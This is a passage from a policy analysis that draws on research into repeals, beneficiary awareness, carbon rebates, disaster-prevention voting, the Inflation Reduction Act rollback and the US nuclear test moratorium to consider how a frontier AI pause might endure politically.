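The reforms in the previous comparison show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Leaving aside the procurement reforms, which were a series of measures, only the Airline Deregulation Act passed while one party held the presidency and both chambers. Congress passed the tax, Medicare, clean air and farm laws under divided government, and each later lost all or much of its original design. Someone who knew Maltzman and Shipan's finding, but nothing about hubs or the closing of the Civil Aeronautics Board, would have picked the airline law as the most likely to last. Five laws are too few to show which explanation matters more. A test would need data on a large sample of laws, covering both the politics of enactment and whether each law closed an agency or attracted investment.

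Studies disagree more sharply about party-line laws. Patashnik and Zelizer suspected, without systematic data, that these laws are fragile. Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that control by a single party can help a law last. Ragusa and Birkhead's results suggest that this advantage runs out when a united opposition returns to power after a long absence, which is the greatest threat. A party-line law might therefore keep its original terms for years and then suddenly be at risk of repeal.

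### What the counts leave out

Spending programmes are easier to follow than regulations because they leave a record in the budget. Kasdin's data and those of Berry, Burden and Howell cover spending programmes. A programme has plainly ended when it loses its funding, but no similar record shows when inspectors stop enforcing a rule.

Amendment is also an ambiguous outcome, because it can strengthen or weaken a law. A study that treats every amendment as a loss of durability would count the 1939 and 1950 improvements to Social Security as losses. Maltzman and Shipan recognise this, and in their later project they examined whether an amendment's backers had supported or opposed the original law. That is a reasonable but inconclusive clue to the amendment's purpose, since a law's supporters may accept a weakening amendment to avoid something worse.

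Counts of repeal err in the opposite direction and can make a law look more intact than it is. Scheffler (2024) describes the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, important provisions that Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back. Some never took effect, and others disappeared with little public notice. Scheffler attributes these losses partly to trade-offs between enacting the law and entrenching it, and considers the surviving law far more modest than the one President Obama signed. A list of major repeals would still count the Act as surviving because the 2017 repeal attempt failed. It would also count the sulphur dioxide law as surviving, although its allowances sell for a cent.

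None of these researchers sorted laws by Wilson's categories, so their averages mix popular benefits with rules that impose concentrated costs. The yearly rates for federal programmes therefore cannot be applied to a frontier AI pause. The finding about wartime laws may be more relevant, though the comparison is an inference. If Congress adopted a pause after a serious accident, opponents could argue that the emergency was over, as they can after a war. But a war usually has a recognised end, whereas legislators might never agree on when the danger from advanced AI had passed.

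## Surveys and experiments on whether people notice and defend what a law gives them

A count of repeals doesn't show whether the people who gained from a law knew about the gain or tried to keep it. Researchers have studied this with surveys, experiments and election returns, mostly for laws that pay people. Someone who overlooks a payment is unlikely to notice a slightly lower risk, so these laws are a favourable test of whether people notice what a law gives them.

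### Older Americans and Social Security

In the United States, richer people usually participate more in politics than poorer people. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found an exception on the issue of Social Security. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older Americans got more than 80 per cent of their income from the program, while the richest fifth got 18 per cent. If people act to protect what they depend on, poorer pensioners should be more active on this issue than richer ones.

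Campbell tested this with a 1990 survey that asked Social Security recipients whether they had ever complained to an elected official about their payments, considered a candidate's position on Social Security when voting, or given campaign money partly because of it. The richest recipients were less likely to have done any of these things, and the pattern was clearest for complaining to officials.

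Several things made it easier for poorer pensioners to act. Older people reported more than 12 hours of free time a day, while people aged 35 to 49 reported five. Political parties contacted poor pensioners as often as rich ones. Recipients had also paid into Social Security, so claiming it carried no stigma. In a 1981 survey, 81 per cent of people aged 65 and over said they followed news about Social Security closely, compared with 54 per cent of younger adults.

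In the 1980s, older Americans sent officials many more letters when Social Security or Medicare seemed at risk, and those with more to lose reacted more strongly.

The 1990 survey was conducted at a single point in time, so it could not track people before and after they began to receive a pension. But richer people are normally more active because they have more education, money and useful contacts. Here poorer people were more active, which makes dependence on the programme a convincing explanation. The evidence that people were defending the law itself is weaker, because some of the letters probably asked an official to fix a personal problem with a payment.

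This constituency also took time to form. Campbell told Harvard Magazine that Social Security made older people a political force by giving them money and free time, but the programme, enacted in 1935, did not pay benefits widely until the 1950s.

### Benefits that people do not connect with government

To study the effects of the G.I. Bill, the political scientist Suzanne Mettler surveyed Second World War veterans about half a century after the war. Those who had used its education benefits had joined more civic associations and taken part in more political activity than those who had not, even when she compared men of similar background and schooling. She attributed part of the difference to the programme's treatment of veterans as citizens who had earned a right.

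Veterans chose whether to enrol, however, and the men who signed up for courses may have been more likely to join clubs anyway. Most had finished with the programme within a few years, so their later activity reflected civic commitment more than a defence of their own benefits.

Mettler's *The Submerged State* (2011) examines benefits that reach people through the tax system or private companies. A 2008 survey first asked people whether they had ever used a government social programme, then asked about specific programmes by name. Of those who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest, 60 per cent had answered no to the first question, as had 44 per cent of Social Security recipients.

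The Social Security figure is hard to reconcile with Campbell's letter writers unless many pensioners think they bought their benefit with their contributions. They may reject the label "social programme" and still know whom to blame if the payment shrinks.

A benefit can last even if people don't notice it, since tax breaks outlast spending programmes in Kasdin's data. Builders and estate agents also have a large stake in the mortgage deduction, whatever homeowners think of it. Public ignorance does more damage when a law has no such organised defenders.

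### Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act

In 2008, more people in Oregon wanted places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, than the state could offer, so it held a lottery for the chance to apply. The winners and losers were alike on average, which made the lottery close to an ideal experiment. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein matched the lottery records to voting records and found that Medicaid raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7 per cent, or seven extra voters for every hundred who would have voted anyway. They found no increase in later elections up to 2010.

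The Affordable Care Act allowed a larger comparison because the Supreme Court let states refuse to expand Medicaid. The political scientists Joshua Clinton and Michael Sances compared similar counties in states that did and did not expand it in 2014. Voter registration rose in the expansion states and was still higher in 2016, but turnout was higher only in 2014. States were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but the changes were largest where the most people qualified, as one would expect if Medicaid caused them.

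Neither study shows that the new voters supported the programme, and a short-lived rise in turnout does little to protect a law that opponents may attack ten years later.

Opinion of the Act as a whole changed most when people might lose it. In polls by the health research organisation KFF, 43 per cent of Americans viewed it favourably in November 2016, and about half did by the middle of 2017, when Congress was debating repeal. That fits Campbell's evidence on threats and the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. But the polls don't show whether people were reacting to the threat of repeal or to the arrival of President Trump, whose opponents might have rallied to any law he attacked. Support did not fall back after repeal failed, which suggests the change was more than a brief protest.

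### Carbon rebates in Canada and Switzerland

A carbon tax raises the price of fuel, which drivers notice whenever they fill up. Many economists have proposed returning the money to the public in equal payments, so that most households get back more than they pay and have a reason to keep the tax. Such payments usually raise support for the tax in surveys about hypothetical policies. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in Canada and Switzerland, the only countries that were then making such payments.

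Canada's federal carbon charge began in April 2019 at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne and applied in provinces without an equivalent scheme. The rebate depended on province and household size, with a supplement for rural areas. One adult per household claimed it as a credit on an income tax return. According to Canada's Parliamentary Budget Office, 80 per cent of households would get back more than they paid.

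The researchers surveyed the same people up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. They began with 3,313 people in five provinces, of whom 899 completed every round. Ontario and Saskatchewan had the federal charge and rebate. The other three provinces, which initially had their own carbon pricing, served as a comparison. In July 2019, just after the first rebates, they asked people what they had received.

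| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Believed that they had received a rebate | 55% | 75% |
| Average guess at its size | $149 | $268 |
| True average | $217 | $444 |
| Average guess among those who knew they had received one | $198 | $315 |

More than one in ten people in Alberta and British Columbia, where there was no federal rebate, thought they had received one. This suggests that some of the correct answers in Ontario and Saskatchewan were guesses too.

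Support for carbon pricing hardly changed. In Ontario it ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, but only to 32 per cent. Party loyalty mattered far more. In the last round, 81 per cent of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, compared with 13 per cent of Conservatives.

Because some people had not noticed the rebate, the researchers also tested whether showing it to them would change their support for the policy. They showed a random half of 605 respondents in the two rebate provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate marked on it. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but their support did not change. They also became less likely to believe that the rebate covered what they paid, and this shift was concentrated among Conservatives. Seeing the rebate may also have reminded them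 of the tax, and the researchers gave them no figure for its cost.

Switzerland, where the debate was far less heated, had been returning carbon tax revenue for over a decade. In 2019 every resident received 5.35 francs a month as a discount on health insurance. Only 12 per cent of the 1,050 people surveyed knew that the revenue went back to the public, and 85 per cent did not know about the discount. The researchers asked a random half to leave their computers and find their insurance forms, then showed them a sample form with the discount highlighted. Support for the existing tax rose by about 0.19 points on a four-point scale, but support for even a small tax increase did not rise. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised both the tax and the rebates.

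These experiments measured the effect of learning about a rebate once. Everyone eligible was already being paid, so the experiments could not measure the effect of the money itself, or of years of conspicuous payments. A slower effect was possible, since opinion of city congestion charges has improved as residents got used to them. In a 2022 post for the Smart Prosperity Institute, the researchers suggested mailing cheques to make the rebates harder to miss, and noted that Ottawa already planned to do so.

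### The end of Canada's consumer charge

From July 2022 the Canadian government paid the rebate every three months, separately from tax refunds. The carbon charge kept rising and reached $80 a tonne in April 2024. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". The Liberal government weakened its case in October 2023 by suspending the charge on home heating oil for three years, which gave people who used other fuels a reason to ask for the same relief.

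Mark Carney, a Liberal, became prime minister in March 2025 and cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. Households received a last rebate that month. The charge on large industrial emitters, which few voters saw, stayed in place.

The party that had created the consumer charge therefore ended it after six years, just before a general election, although it had designed the policy so that most households would gain. A single case cannot show that rebates never build support. Consumer prices had risen steeply in 2021 and 2022, and people angry about the cost of living could easily blame the charge. But the more frequent payments did not create a constituency strong enough to save it, which is consistent with the 2019 and 2020 surveys.

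### Votes for relief and for preparation

The only benefit some laws offer is a lower chance of harm. The best-known evidence on whether voters reward this kind of benefit comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness with county results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparing for them, through measures such as flood control.

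Their statistical model compares each county with itself at other elections, after removing national swings and accounting for disaster damage and the previous vote. It measures spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so that a few very large payments do not dominate the result. The estimated effect of relief was 0.454. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person would thus add

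0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77

percentage points to the vote for the president's party, which works out at one extra vote for about $27,000. For preparedness the estimate was slightly below zero. Even the top of its margin of error, about 0.07, is less than a sixth of the effect of relief, so the study had enough data to rule out an equal reward.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of the preparedness spending that voters were failing to reward. A 1 per cent increase in this spending cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage over one four-year election cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Including benefits in later cycles, discounted for interest and wear on the projects, raised the total to about $15 per dollar. These are averages for the projects the government chose, and the next project on the list would probably save less. The first-cycle estimate is also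 imprecise, with a range of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar from statistical uncertainty alone.

They then tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters might credit the wrong president for a slow project, but they did not reward projects that began and ended within one term either, or especially large ones. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but had no measurable effect when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded it.

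Direct payment cannot be enough by itself, because Canadians also received their carbon rebate directly. A farmer gets disaster relief after an obvious loss and sees no matching tax, whereas the rebate came with a charge that people paid each time they bought petrol.

Voters also cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the levee, just as they could not see a harm that a frontier AI pause had prevented. The election data could not show how much this mattered.

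The study was observational, and counties that had supported the president's party received more relief. Controlling for earlier votes reduces this problem but may not remove it, because an administration could also favour places where it expected to gain votes. The preparedness finding is less open to this objection because the study found no sign that loyal counties received more preparedness money.

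### Do voters dislike prevention, or not hear about it?

Election results show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent said the government should put preventing disasters ahead of relief, and 20 per cent said the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also favoured prevention.

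To make the choice realistic, the researchers described a governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters or declined to do so. Spending more on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. To check that people were not just giving the respectable answer, they had asked for respondents' thoughts on disaster spending before mentioning either option. About as many people brought up prevention (30 per cent) as relief (33 per cent).

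Opinion surveys can still overstate what people will do, as the carbon tax polls did. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked at real votes on 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all measures put to voters in this way over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average. Voters can also read a measure's purpose on the ballot, but nobody points it out to them when a flood is prevented.

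That difference probably explains most of the conflict between the two studies. Everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, but few voters in the counties are likely to have known how much the federal government spent on flood control. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a summary of survey research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, likewise attributes opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than to a lack of personal experience of disasters.

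Politicians also seem to misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically think voters care more about relief than preparedness. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicize prevention, and voters can't reward them for it if they never hear about it.

People therefore seem to approve of prevention without acting on that approval. A disaster can move them to act for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, with 67 per cent support in Los Angeles County, where little of the money would go. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent called flood protection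 their top concern. The second question was narrower, which exaggerates the decline, but the gap is too large for the wording to explain easily.

Governments can also publicise prevention without waiting for a catastrophe. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. The change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere, though the communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage.

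## The Inflation Reduction Act as a test of building support through investment

American Democrats tried to protect their climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, mainly by paying companies, rather than households as the Canadian government did with its carbon charge. The Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy. Democrats knew that much of the money would go to Republican areas, which had open land for factories. They hoped that the representatives of those areas would defend the law, although every Republican in Congress had voted against it.

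This plan could work only if companies built in Republican districts, local people and employers saw that the credits mattered, and their representatives feared losing the investment more than they feared their own party.

In Wilson's terms, the credits were an example of client politics, so they should have been easier to defend than a law that imposes concentrated costs, such as a frontier AI pause.

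### The investment and the forecast

According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, 85 per cent of the investment and 68 per cent of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts. Companies had mostly promised this investment and these jobs, not yet delivered them. The business group E2, which also reported the 85 per cent figure, counted 334 projects that companies had announced in the Act's first two years. It estimated that these would bring $126 billion in investment and 109,278 jobs if companies completed all of them.

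In January 2025, after Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) tried to predict which Republicans would resist. It scored each House Republican on clean energy investment in the district, how closely contested the seat was, and the member's environmental voting record. It named 32 possible opponents of a large-scale repeal. Fourteen had already signed a letter in August 2024 asking party leaders to keep the credits, and the other 18 had high enough scores to join them. The Republican majority was three seats at most, so a few of the 32 could have blocked a bill.

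Mihan and Fankhauser concluded that even a large-scale repeal would be politically difficult, though they warned that party leaders might pressure some of the letter's signatories into voting for one. Their data also give reason for caution, because 23 of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment held seats rated solidly Republican, and only two of the 25 had signed the letter. Most of the money was going to districts where Republicans had little to fear from a Democratic challenger.

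Others were also optimistic. Leah Stokes, a political scientist who studies energy policy, expected corporate lobbying to help save the main credits, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans weigh clean energy incentives as political winds shift*. Biden predicted in December 2024 that undoing the investments would be "politically costly and economically unsound".

### How the representatives voted

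In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a new letter supporting the credits. Siegel and Bikales (2025) reported in *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* that the signatories were warning party leaders they might oppose the budget bill. The leaders won some of them over with changes that included keeping the biofuel credit. In May, 14 of the signatories issued another statement defending the credits.

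The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reported that 13 of the 14 voted for it. The other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had intended to support the bill.

The Senate removed some of the harshest cuts and a proposed tax on certain wind and solar projects. It then passed the bill on 1 July by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie (Moczulewski, Abouhosah and colleagues, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Bill passed in the Senate*). Three Republican senators voted against it, including Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had raised concerns about cuts to Medicaid and about energy projects in his state. President Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis announced he would not seek re-election. The House gave final approval on 3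 July, and Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act the next day.

Of the 20 districts due to receive the largest investments under the manufacturing credit, 17 had Republican representatives, and all 17 still supported Trump's bill, according to Olorunnipa in *Biden’s climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*. Buddy Carter of Georgia, who had signed the 2024 letter, had seven projects and 4,462 jobs in his district. He explained his vote by citing other parts of the bill, including its tax cuts and border security measures.

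### Which credits survived

Congress treated some credits differently from others. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's two-part report, *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

| Credit | Main recipients | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Car buyers and businesses | Ended it for vehicles acquired after 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency | Homeowners | Ended it after 2025 |
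| New wind and solar power | Project developers | Required construction to begin before 5 July 2026, or generation before 2028 |
| Clean hydrogen | Hydrogen producers | Moved the deadline for starting construction from the end of 2032 to the end of 2027 |
| Clean energy parts | Manufacturers and mineral processors | Kept most of it, but ended it early for wind parts and added restrictions |
| Other new zero-emission power, such as nuclear | Project developers | Kept it in full for projects begun before 2033 |
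| Existing nuclear plants | Plant owners | Kept it, with limits on foreign ties |
| Carbon capture | Industrial companies and power plants | Kept it, and paid more for carbon that companies reuse |
| Clean fuels | Fuel producers | Extended it from 2027 to 2029, but paid less for aviation fuel |

Differences in how well beneficiaries were organised explain part of this pattern. In 2023, 487,990 people claimed the credit for new electric vehicles, at an average of $6,709 each, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is a large sum, but most people buy a car only occasionally. Past buyers had already received their money, and many future buyers did not yet know they would want the credit. The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, knows how much its own tax credit is worth each year.

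Being organised was not enough to protect a credit, though. The carmakers' trade association defended the vehicle credits, and solar companies had their own trade groups. The credits that did best also tended to suit industries that Republicans already favoured. For example, the 2025 law raised the payment for captured carbon dioxide that companies pump into old oil fields to match the payment for carbon dioxide stored permanently. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* predicts that this will increase oil production.

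Cost also mattered. Ending the three vehicle credits would save about $190 billion by 2034, which Congress could put towards tax cuts. Noah Kaufman, a researcher at the Center, points out that Congress largely spared technologies that still supply little energy, for which subsidies are relatively cheap. But saving money was not Congress's only aim, since the changes to fuel credits were expected to add $25.7 billion to the deficit.

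### A vote that local factories did influence

In 2023, the House voted on whether to overturn Biden's decision to block new tariffs on some imported solar panels. American panel makers, which competed with the imports, generally wanted the tariffs, but companies that installed imported panels did not. CSIS used the vote to test whether local solar businesses affected how representatives voted.

Most members followed their party, but 12 of the 206 Democrats who voted defied Biden and supported tariffs. With each additional solar factory in their district, representatives were more than twice as likely to vote for tariffs. If a Democrat without a factory had a 4 per cent chance of breaking with the party, doubling it would give 8 per cent, which is still low but could matter in a close vote. The number of solar developers in a district made no measurable difference.

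In that vote, unlike in 2025, representatives could support a local factory without blocking a president's whole programme. The issue also divided the solar industry, so neither choice was clearly a vote for or against clean energy. CSIS suggests this made it easier for members to defect. Eight Republicans also defected, citing local solar businesses, but the study found no statistical link between their votes and the number of developers. The study is therefore better evidence that factories can influence Democrats than that they can influence the Republicans whose support the 2022 Act needed.

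### Whether voters noticed

Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, examined whether people near the new projects gave Biden credit for them. They surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024 and calculated how far each lived from the nearest project. They compared people within the same state and adjusted for differences such as income, education and party.

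The 20 per cent of respondents who lived closest to a project were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had seen one than the 20 per cent who lived farthest away. They were no more likely to hold Biden responsible, even when the project was a factory already in operation. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 7 points, but not a smaller one. Nationally, 49 per cent of people considered their governor very or extremely responsible for clean energy investment, and 41 per cent said the same of Biden. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that only 31 per cent of Republicans gave Biden credit. The question asked about investment in the respondent's state, which may have favoured governors.

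The researchers also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on more of them than the Biden administration did, and Republican governors never credited Biden. Companies thanked a wide range of people and mentioned governors and local officials most often. The researchers suspect that the White House held back because it feared turning Republicans against the projects. When it did comment, it mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which had support from both parties, more often than the 2022 Act. Heatmap's introduction to an interview with Gazmararian described a trade-off between taking credit for a policy and making it durable.

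Election results fit the surveys. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?* compared voters in counties that received clean energy factories with voters in similar counties that did not, and found no gain for Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2024. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also covered races for Congress and governor, and found no consistent reward or punishment in counties with new investment.

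The Kleinman Center's researchers also interviewed people near two Ford battery projects, in Michigan and Kentucky. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but gave most of the credit to state governments. They cared more about protecting public money for their own plant than about protecting the federal policy behind plants elsewhere. Building trades union leaders understood the federal role, but one had trouble persuading his members that Trump would take the benefits away.

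Opponents were better placed to act because they already lived nearby, while many of the future workers had yet to arrive. In Marshall Township, Michigan, three challengers easily defeated local officials who had supported the plant.

### Why the defence failed

Party loyalty best explains the votes. By October 2024, House Republicans had voted 53 times to repeal parts of the Act, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*. A Republican in a safe seat has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat, and Tillis's experience showed how publicly Trump might punish dissent. Party loyalty also explains why the Oxford forecast failed. Investment gave Republicans a reason to ask for changes to the bill, but not a strong enough one to defeat it.

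But loyalty to Trump has not always decided such votes. In 2017, during his first term, the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act failed after a public backlash. Olorunnipa reports much less protest over the climate law, which most voters barely knew.

The budget procedure made party loyalty more powerful. Congress cut the credits through reconciliation, which avoids the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, as Akin Gump's *Significant Cuts to IRA Clean Energy Tax Credits* explains. Democrats had passed the Act the same way in 2022. The 2025 bill also contained tax cuts that Republicans badly wanted, and cutting the credits helped pay for them. The need for a new law usually protects tax breaks, but it was little help in 2025 because Republicans were passing a large tax law anyway.

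Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under Biden, argued in Inside Climate News' *What Does the ‘Big Beautiful’ Debate Tell Us About the Politics* of the IRA that the Act looked expensive because so many companies had responded to it. The more they invested, the more money Congress could save by cutting the tax credits.

The Act also had less than three years to build support. Companies had announced $843 billion of clean energy investment since 2022 but had spent only $321 billion, or 38 per cent, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks, putting companies in limbo*. A large battery plant in Ohio had hired about 450 of the 2,200 workers it would need at full capacity. Many people who might have called their representatives to defend their jobs had not yet been hired.

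More time would probably have produced more defenders of the Act, but perhaps not enough. The Kleinman Center's researchers doubt that passing it earlier would have changed much, because both states had been courting manufacturers for decades and Ford had announced the Kentucky plant before the Act passed. Residents near operating factories were no more likely to credit Biden either. But employees may respond more strongly than neighbours, and the survey did not study them separately.

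Investment also made some local leaders complacent about defending the credits, because they assumed that Ford had spent too much to pull back. In December 2025, Ford announced that both plants would shift away from electric vehicle batteries and that it would lay off many of the Kentucky workers. Like the airlines' hubs, the battery plants depended on federal policy, but their local supporters did not recognise this.

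Finally, Congress could easily cut some of the Act's credits and keep others. Each industry could therefore try to save only its own credit, and lawmakers could satisfy the biofuel producers without helping the solar developers. This helps to explain why some credits survived the bill, though not why the bill passed.

### Whether partial survival counts as success

Some defenders of the strategy think its critics expected too much. Kupzok (2025), in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, argues that the Act brought environmentalists together with green industries and industries that could become green. He still considers this the most promising way to sustain emissions cuts. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* points out that the Act, unlike the Affordable Care Act, never provoked a mass movement against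 it, and calls this a significant achievement of policy design.

Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* takes the opposite view, that the strategy did not win elections for Democrats or Republican votes where they were needed. The New Republic adds that the 2025 law did the most damage to the parts of the Act that were expected to cut emissions most. Measured by expected emissions cuts, the Act lost more than a count of surviving credits suggests.

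Survival is evidence of policy feedback only if the Act helped create the interests that defended it. Nuclear operators, oil companies and biofuel producers were influential long before 2022, and biofuels and carbon capture already had tax credits. These industries might have won the same protection without the Act.

The manufacturing credit is better evidence, because the Act created it and many of the factories were new. Congress's tax analysts estimated in 2023 that repealing it would save $100.8 billion between 2026 and 2033. They expected the restrictions in the 2025 law to save $48.8 billion, which suggests about half of the credit's value survived. New manufacturers may therefore have protected part of the credit, as Peltzman's model would predict for an organised group. But many Republicans also wanted to compete with China in manufacturing, and the votes do not show how much the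 manufacturers' lobbying mattered.

Companies cancelled $34.8 billion of clean energy projects in 2025, along with more than 38,000 current and future jobs, according to E2. Gazmararian and colleagues suggest that losing a project may mobilise people more than gaining one did. In March 2026, 122 House Democrats proposed a bill to restore the clean energy tax credits, as reported in SEEC's *House Democrats Want Clean Energy Tax Credits Back* (2026).

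## Bans and moratoria: who defended them and how they ended

A frontier AI pause would forbid an activity that companies profit from, so earlier bans resemble it more closely than deregulation or subsidies like those in the Inflation Reduction Act do. Governments have halted nuclear tests, offshore drilling, the production of ozone-destroying chemicals, the combination of banking with securities trading, and some research on dangerous viruses. The shortest of these bans lasted three years and the longest 66.

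### Paying weapons laboratories to stop testing

At the height of the Cold War, the United States exploded about one nuclear weapon a week in the Nevada desert, according to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). In 1992 Congress limited testing through the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment to an energy spending bill. The amendment stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 to fix particular safety or reliability problems. It banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested.

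The ban threatened the main work of the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, which designed the nuclear explosives. The armed forces lost their most direct proof that the weapons worked. Everyone would share the hoped-for benefit, a slower arms race.

*The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel 2019) describes how the laboratories came to accept the ban. In the spring of 1993 they asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests, including three for Britain. She invited outside experts, including von Hippel, a physicist, to a meeting with the laboratory directors. He and a retired Livermore weapons expert doubted that the tests met the law's conditions. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missiles, and the Navy had already refused it. Another physicist, Sidney Drell, wanted to allow the tests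 anyway because he thought the Senate would never ratify a test ban treaty without the directors' support.

O'Leary was not persuaded. Von Hippel recalls that the director of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electronics, then told her they could see it her way if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

President Clinton sided with O'Leary against his secretaries of defence and state. Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the weapons without exploding them, and the White House guaranteed at least $3.6 billion a year for weapons work. The directors helped decide how to spend the money. Livermore, which some officials had considered redundant after the Cold War, received a $3.5 billion laser facility. Both design laboratories bought powerful computers to simulate explosions and checked the results against subcritical experiments,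 which use plutonium but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. When Clinton announced in 1995 that he would negotiate a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, he cited the directors' assurances, according to the Department of Energy (2015).

The programme did not persuade everyone, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. James Schlesinger, a former defence and energy secretary who had argued for testing at O'Leary's meeting, said the directors themselves had reported a slow loss of confidence in the weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*. Opponents also doubted that anyone could detect very small tests by other countries.

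By then the legal ban had probably ended too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the clause that lifts the prohibition if a foreign state tests after 30 September 1996, and India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. Under that wording, no later president needed Congress to repeal the ban. The moratorium continued because successive presidents chose to keep it.

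The stewardship programme made that choice easier. Since 2002, the law has required the laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces to assess the weapons every year, so a president who wants to test for technical reasons has to explain why the experts are wrong. Stewardship has been expensive. By 2019, the United States was spending well above Cold War levels on its weapons programme, with about 80 per cent fewer operational weapons than at the end of the Cold War. Von Hippel attributes part of the increase to poor management and perhaps to the profit-seeking groups that run the laboratories.

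### The pressure to test again

In 2020, officials in the first Trump administration discussed a nuclear test to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms talks, but held none, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). In October 2025, Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. His officials accuse Russia and China of conducting secret nuclear explosions too small to detect easily, which both governments deny.

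What he meant is still unclear. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026). In August another official defended preparations for explosive tests (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026). On 30 September the agency that maintains the weapons set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, in what it described as a non-nuclear experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026).

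Since 1992, the law has included a condition that lifts the ban if a foreign state tests. A defence bill before the Senate in 2025 contained the same condition, and the Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would therefore end the moratorium.

Some politicians have tried to restore a legal barrier. Representative Dina Titus of Nevada proposed a ban on explosive nuclear tests, and five senators from Nevada, New Mexico and Arizona proposed requiring congressional approval for them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nevada would host any tests, and the Los Alamos and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories are in New Mexico.

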